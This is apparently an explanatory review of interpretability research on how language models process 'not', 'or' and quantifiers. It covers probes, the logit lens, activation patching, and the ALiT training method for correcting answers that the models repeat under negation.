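| Familiar, like "sleeping" | 78 | 95 |
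| Invented, like "asneld" | 62 | 75 |
| Invented, like "blelming" | 88 | 65 |

People extended the restriction to new words that resemble "asleep", though less strongly, and GPT-5.4 did not. The comparison is rough, because people produced sentences while GPT-5.4 chose between two. When Bonial and colleagues asked directly, the leading models almost always identified which invented words belonged with "asleep". A model can therefore recognize a category without applying the rule that goes with it. Likewise, a correct explanation of "not" would be poor evidence that a model follows the word when it completes a sentence.

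Invented words could also be used to test the meaning of "not", "or" and "all", which none of these experiments does. An example is "All glempkits are tropmirs. This is not a tropmir, so it cannot be a ___." The answer is "glempkit", and a model that repeated the more frequent or more recent noun would wrongly answer "tropmir". The wording would have to vary, since arguments of this form are common in logic textbooks and a model could have learned the pattern from them. The Self-Contained Neg Test also states the necessary fact in the prompt, but it uses real verbs and professions, which a model may already associate with other words.

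## Looking inside the model for the effect of negation

BERT-large predicted "fly" after "Birds cannot", but "cannot" may still have changed something inside the model. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) looked for traces of negation in BERT and RoBERTa. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a sentence contained "not" from the vector of one other randomly chosen word in it. Half of the 80,000 sentences contained "not", so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored between 72% and 77%, depending on the model.

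The vectors of other words therefore contain information about "not", even in models that often give the same answer with and without it. One possible explanation is that this information doesn't affect the answer. A probe is a separate program, so it can detect details of a vector that the model's later layers don't use.

Probes can detect other words about as well as "not". Kletz and colleagues also trained probes to detect "big", "often", "house" and "wrote" in RoBERTa-large, and these scored 75% to 81%, compared with 77% for "not". The comparison is not exact, because a probe may detect "house" from the topic of the sentence, while "not" fits any topic.

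They also tested whether the trace was stronger within the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the scope ends at the comma. The probes for RoBERTa-large did 2.6 percentage points better on words inside the scope than on words outside it at the same distance from "not". But the probes for "wrote", "house" and "often" did 3.3 to 5.5 points better on words in the same clause than on words in other clauses. The model seems to keep track of clauses in general, which could produce the result for "not" even if the model doesn't treat negation specially.

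### Changing a model's internal values

As with attention weights, researchers have to change a model's internal values to find out whether it uses a trace. Zhang and colleagues did this by resetting whole groups of layers, but other methods can test much smaller parts.

In each layer of a typical language model, two kinds of component add something to a token's vector. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network, made up of thousands of units called neurons, then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector h at the final token determines the score of every possible next word. Leaving out a rescaling step,

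h = e + Σ (aᵢ + mᵢ) and s(w) = u(w) · h,

where e is the token's initial vector, aᵢ and mᵢ are the additions from attention and the feed-forward network in layer i, and u(w) is a fixed vector for the word w. Because h is a sum, each word's score is also a sum, with one contribution from each component.

The logit lens uses this fact. It multiplies u(w) by a single addition, or by the vector at an earlier layer, to show which words that part of the model scores highest. If one head adds −2 to the score of "bird" and +1 to the score of "fish", it lowers the odds of "bird" against "fish" by a factor of e³, or about 20. The lens shows only this direct effect, but later layers may also use the addition in other ways.

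Activation patching tests causes more directly. A researcher runs the model on "A robin is a" and on "A robin is not a", then repeats the second run with one internal value copied from the first. If "bird" becomes much more likely, the replaced value carried part of the effect of "not". Researchers can also use ablation, which means switching off a component.

Even a causal result may apply only to one type of sentence. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model affects how the model responds to negation. Switching them off made the model less sensitive to negation on one dataset but, by the same measure, more sensitive on another.

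### The right direction but the wrong answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* describes a test of six models with about 7 billion parameters each, before any training to follow instructions. It has 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings. One negated prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", and its affirmative partner has "indeed" in place of "not". Each pair comes with two answers, here "frog" and "dog". For either prompt P, let

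d(P) = s(dog | P) − s(frog | P),

which is the logarithm of how many times as likely "dog" is as "frog". The test then uses two measures:

- Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs with d(negated) > 0.
- Sensitivity is the share of pairs with d(negated) > d(affirmative).

In the earlier example, "not" lowered the odds of "bird" against "fish" from 80:1 to 3:1. If we use these words in place of "frog" and "dog", d rises from −4.4 to −1.1. The pair counts as a success for sensitivity but a failure for accuracy, and it can also count as a failure for overlap@1.

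The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, without late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
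| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Negation almost always moved the odds in the right direction, but in about half of the prompts it did not move them far enough. The choice of answer words made little difference. When the researchers averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, sensitivity was 97% to 99% and accuracy on negated prompts was 53% to 64%.

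Sensitivity is a lenient measure, however, because even a tiny shift counts as a success. Some of the shift may also come from "indeed", which could make "frog" more likely than it would be in a plain sentence. A third prompt with neither word would show how much of the difference comes from "not".

### What the later layers do

To disable attention, the researchers let each token attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no content. These two tokens already received 64% to 80% of the attention from the end of the prompt, so the change is less drastic than it sounds. The researchers disabled attention from one layer onward and tried every layer as the starting point. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model, such as layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1.

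Their explanation is that the middle layers process negation correctly, but some later heads then promote "frog" because of its association with "amphibian". Disabling these heads removes the shortcut. By the best starting layer, accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to normal, so the model did not need the later attention to name an amphibian.

The shortcut can explain only part of the problem. Disabling late attention closed 22% to 41% of the accuracy gap between negated and affirmative prompts, and about a third of answers to negated prompts were still wrong. The researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they report the improvement on, so the gain may be smaller on new prompts.

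An accuracy near 50% could also mean that the models were guessing, so the researchers tested OLMo 2 at different points in its pretraining. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage, but its accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose again and leveled off. Accuracy would fall like this if the model learned that frogs are amphibians before it learned to give "not" enough weight, but not if it were guessing. The result shows that the bias toward the affirmative answer arises in pretraining. It doesn't show that the late attention heads cause the bias at that stage, because the researchers measured only accuracy at the earlier points.

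### Building a representation of "not a gas"

A model naming an animal that is not an amphibian could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could first make all animals more likely and then suppress the amphibians. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that promotes other animals, such as mammals. *How Language Models Process Negation* calls these suppression and construction, and reports evidence of both in Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

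In the early layers, information about "not" reaches the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the vector for "amphibian" whether the prompt was negated. This again shows only that the information can be read from the vector, and a classifier could probably detect almost any word that close to "amphibian".

Interventions on the model show that its middle layers causally affect how it handles negation. Disabling attention at the final token around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 raised accuracy. Copying attention outputs from the affirmative run into the negated one also showed an effect of the middle layers.

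The researchers then applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18. They recorded the ten words that each output promoted most and asked another language model which of these were related to the negated phrase. In more than 80% of prompts, at least one layer promoted a related word, such as "solid" for "not a gas" or "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 30%, at least one layer strongly suppressed a word related to the phrase without "not", such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both effects were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most harm.

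The researchers conclude that construction plays the larger role. The causal experiments support the importance of layer 14, but the percentages are weak evidence about which process matters more. Each prompt had up to 90 promoted words, and a single match was enough for the prompt to count. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than relate to "Asia", so chance matches are more likely for construction. "America" could also appear because people often mention the two continents together. Applying the same procedure to the affirmative prompts would show how often "America" appears without "not".

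### Three changes when a model avoids "Madrid"

In the test by Yoon and colleagues, eight models repeated 37% to 71% of their answers to questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and did so more often when they were confident. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, also judged whether answers matched. This probably had little effect on the rates, since its judgments agreed with people's in 98% of a sample.

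To find the cause, they examined four of the open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The results from inside these models are therefore not direct evidence about GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. The most detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B, in cases where it successfully changed its answer.

Activation patching showed that "not" has little direct effect on the end of the prompt. It first affects words such as "the capital of", which then affect the final token in the middle layers. In those layers, negation changes the final token's vector in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average change brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases, but the subtraction worked much less well in other models. At the layers chosen for a direct comparison, it raised the share of original answers from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3 12B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5,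 but did not raise it in Llama 3.1.

In the layers after this point, Yoon and colleagues found three changes:

- Some attention heads normally read "Spain" and support "Madrid". Under negation, they pay less attention to "Spain".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of" and support cities in general.
- Some neurons favor particular cities, such as "Paris".

They tested the importance of these components by setting five heads and 256 neurons to the values they would have had without negation. This restored the original answer in 56% of cases. It also moved the model's preference between the two answers 35% of the way back to its value without negation, compared with 2% for the same number of randomly chosen components.

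The three roles overlap. Removing one of the heads that supported cities in general made the original answer about four times as likely, so this head also helped to suppress that answer. Doubling the neurons' response to negation made the original answer almost 4,000 times less likely and the substitute about three times less likely. These neurons therefore seem to mainly suppress the original answer, though they also influence which substitute the model prefers.

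### Favored substitutes

The models tended to give the same substitute answer to many negated questions of one type. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will be right about Spain but wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared questions whose original answer was also the model's most frequent answer under negation with the rest. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set, the model changed its answer less often in the first group.

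Part of this difference may come from how they identified the favorites. They counted the answers to the same negated questions, including repeated answers. If a model often repeats "Paris" for questions about France, those repetitions help make "Paris" its most frequent answer. Using a separate set of questions to find the favorites would avoid this problem.

The neurons provide more direct evidence. Within a category such as cities, negation tended to make them promote similar answers even when the original answers differed. The model therefore does not seem to base its substitute answer on which answer the question excludes.

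### Trying to correct the failures

Yoon and colleagues also found the same changes, though weaker, when the models repeated their answers. One head in Gemma 3 12B reduced its attention to the subject from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it didn't.

They then strengthened the changes. One experiment removed everything five attention heads contributed by attending to the subject, and another doubled the response of 256 neurons to negation. The table gives the percentage of repeated answers that stayed the same.

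| Model | Heads | Neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 |

The neurons made a clear difference, but more than half of the failures remained in every model. The heads made little difference except in the smallest model. If the main problem were that these heads still read too much from the subject, removing that information should have helped more. The heads also did not support the original answer more strongly on the questions the models got wrong. These results support the view that the correction is too weak, but they don't explain why some answers are harder to suppress than others.

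### Training as a test of the explanation

If the model's response to "not" has the right direction but is too weak, amplifying it should help. Yoon and colleagues tested this with a method they call Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). For each word w, it computes a target score

t(w) = s(w) + β [s₋(w) − s(w)],

where s(w) is the score without negation and s₋(w) the score with it. If β is 1, the target is the model's normal response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the effect of negation. The method picks the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, that puts another word ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer led without negation.

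For example, suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 without negation, and negation changes the scores to 8 and 7. "Madrid" originally led by 4, so "Paris" must lead by 4 in the target scores. Multiplying the changes by β gives targets of 10 − 2β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris". The required lead makes β = 8/3, so the targets are about 4.7 and 8.7. The correction needs to be larger when the model is more confident in its original answer.

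They trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, one of the six question sets, and compared ALiT with three common methods. The table gives the results in percent for new PopQA questions and for the other five sets. Variety is 100 minus the share of the most frequent answer, averaged over question types.

| Training | PopQA: changed answer | PopQA: right type | PopQA: variety | Other sets: changed answer | Other sets: right type | Other sets: variety |
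|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| To give a specified other answer | 96.8 | 100 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| To avoid the original answer | 99.9 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| To prefer another answer to the original | 100 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

ALiT raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on PopQA and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other sets. The answers were still varied and of the right type, and the model's average on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. ALiT relied only on the model's own response to negation and a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary questions, so its success is good evidence that this response already points in a useful direction.

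It is weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation. Yoon and colleagues do not compare ALiT with a version that uses the same β for every question, so it is unclear whether adapting β to the model's confidence matters. Training the model to give specified answers changed just as many answers without relying on the explanation.

That method also shows that a changed answer can prove little. Its variety of 8% means that one stock answer made up about 92% of the replies to a typical type of PopQA question. When the original answer was the model's favorite, this training lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised the share to 40.2% in those cases, and to 67.1% when the original answer was not the favorite. Both ALiT figures are well below its overall rates, so they presumably come from a different selection or weighting of questions.

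Checking the type of answer rules out the random replies that Rezaei and Blanco warned about, but it doesn't rule out a stock reply or show that the new answer is correct. If a person is both a painter and a writer, changing "painter" to "writer" still gives a wrong answer when the question is what the person's occupation is not.

### Do different prompts explain the disagreement?

In both accounts, information about "not" first reaches other words in the prompt and then the final token in the middle layers, where the model suppresses some words and promotes others. The accounts disagree about what the model promotes and why it fails. *How Language Models Process Negation* describes a new representation of the negated phrase, which late attention heads then override. Yoon and colleagues describe a preference for certain substitutes and a correction that is often too weak.

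Some of this disagreement probably comes from the prompts. "Not a gas" picks out a fairly natural group, solids and liquids, so a model can learn a representation of it. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes one city and leaves thousands, with no obvious opposite. A model can give a default answer such as "Paris" to the second prompt, but no single material would be right for both "not a gas" and "not a solid". The tests also differ in that one compares the scores of fixed answers from models without instruction training, while the other lets instruction-trained models answer freely.

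The accounts may also describe the same process in different terms. "America" might be part of a representation the model builds of "not in Asia", or it might be the model's default alternative to any continent. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the words the model promotes for "not in Asia", "not in Europe" and "not in America". The words should change to fit each phrase if the model constructs its meaning, but if "America" is a default, the model should still promote it strongly for "not in America".

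Two experiments tested whether attention shortcuts explain why models fail at negation. Disabling all attention in the late layers raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on phrases like "not an amphibian" by 17 percentage points. In the instruction-trained version, removing what five attention heads read from the subject changed only 3% of the repeated answers. The smaller effect suggests that attention shortcuts matter less for questions about single facts, but the second experiment left all the other heads in place. Running both experiments on the same model with both types of prompt would show whether the prompts account for the difference.

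### Whether suppression and a favorite substitute are enough

A model can learn a semantic constraint without reasoning as people do. "Not" only rules out certain answers, so "Paris" is a good answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", even if the model gives the same reply for Portugal and Italy. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts in which people first think of the answer to the question without "not" and then exclude it. They also note later research suggesting that people don't always do this in separate steps.

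The key test of the exclusion is whether it works when the model's favorite is the wrong answer. A model that relied entirely on a stock reply of "Paris" would always fail for France. Before the extra training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34% of cases in which its favorite was also the original answer, compared with 53% of the others. This suggests that the model sometimes suppresses the excluded answer, but not reliably.

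Together with the high sensitivity scores, this is good evidence that models have learned part of the constraint. "Not" shifts probabilities in the right direction for many subjects, and removing the components that produce the shift changes the answer. But neither study tests whether the shift depends on the rest of the sentence, as it should after "not a fish but a" or when two negations cancel out. A model that makes roughly the same change for every "not" could fail on such sentences. The studies also don't cover negation without a separate word, as in "unhappy".

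### "Or", "and" and quantifiers

The closest study of "or" inside a model concerns repeated options. The prompts in *France or Spain or Germany or France* describe someone who will go to France or Spain for one subject, or to Germany or France for another. The researchers used activation patching to test whether a model distinguishes the two mentions of France. They replaced the vector of a later, ambiguous "France" with the vector from one of the two mentions. If the person would go to France or Spain for physics, the vector from that mention of France made "physics" a more likely continuation, while the vector from the other mention favored the other subject.

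They then examined nine heads in Llama 2 7B that help the model copy earlier text. These heads attended strongly to the second "France" when the context gave a reason to repeat it, but not when the repetition was redundant. The heads were much less active if the prompt had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France". The order doesn't change the meaning of "or", and it had no significant effect on people's answers. The model's behavior therefore depends partly on matching sequences of words.

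This study shows how a model tracks options and what determines whether it repeats one. It does not isolate the contribution of "or", because the redundant prompts differ from the others in several ways. A more direct test would replace "or" with "and" and change nothing else.

In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested how models that process both text and pictures handle quantifiers. They first asked ten models simple questions, such as whether all of the blocks on a table were red when 12 were red and 8 were blue. Only two, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, were nearly perfect on every type of question. Many of the others answered "no" even when all of the objects had the right color. The test is easier for "some" because "yes" was the right answer to every question that contained it.

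The researchers then told the two successful models that all bears, bears in general, or some bears had an invented property such as being "daxable", and asked whether a particular bear had it. Both models were most likely to answer "yes" after "all" and least likely after "some", which matches the pattern in children and adults.

In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors even when their wording differed. "Every bear" was close to "all bears", and "certain bears" was close to "some bears". This makes a simple explanation based on word forms less likely. But as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge, they did not show that these vectors cause the model's answers, so the evidence has the same limitation as the probes for "not". Researchers could test for causation by copying the vector for an "all" sentence into a "some" sentence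 and checking whether the model becomes more likely to answer "yes".

There seems to be no comparable causal study of how "and", "all", "some" or "no" affects a model's predictions, or of how a model represents the words that "or" rules out.
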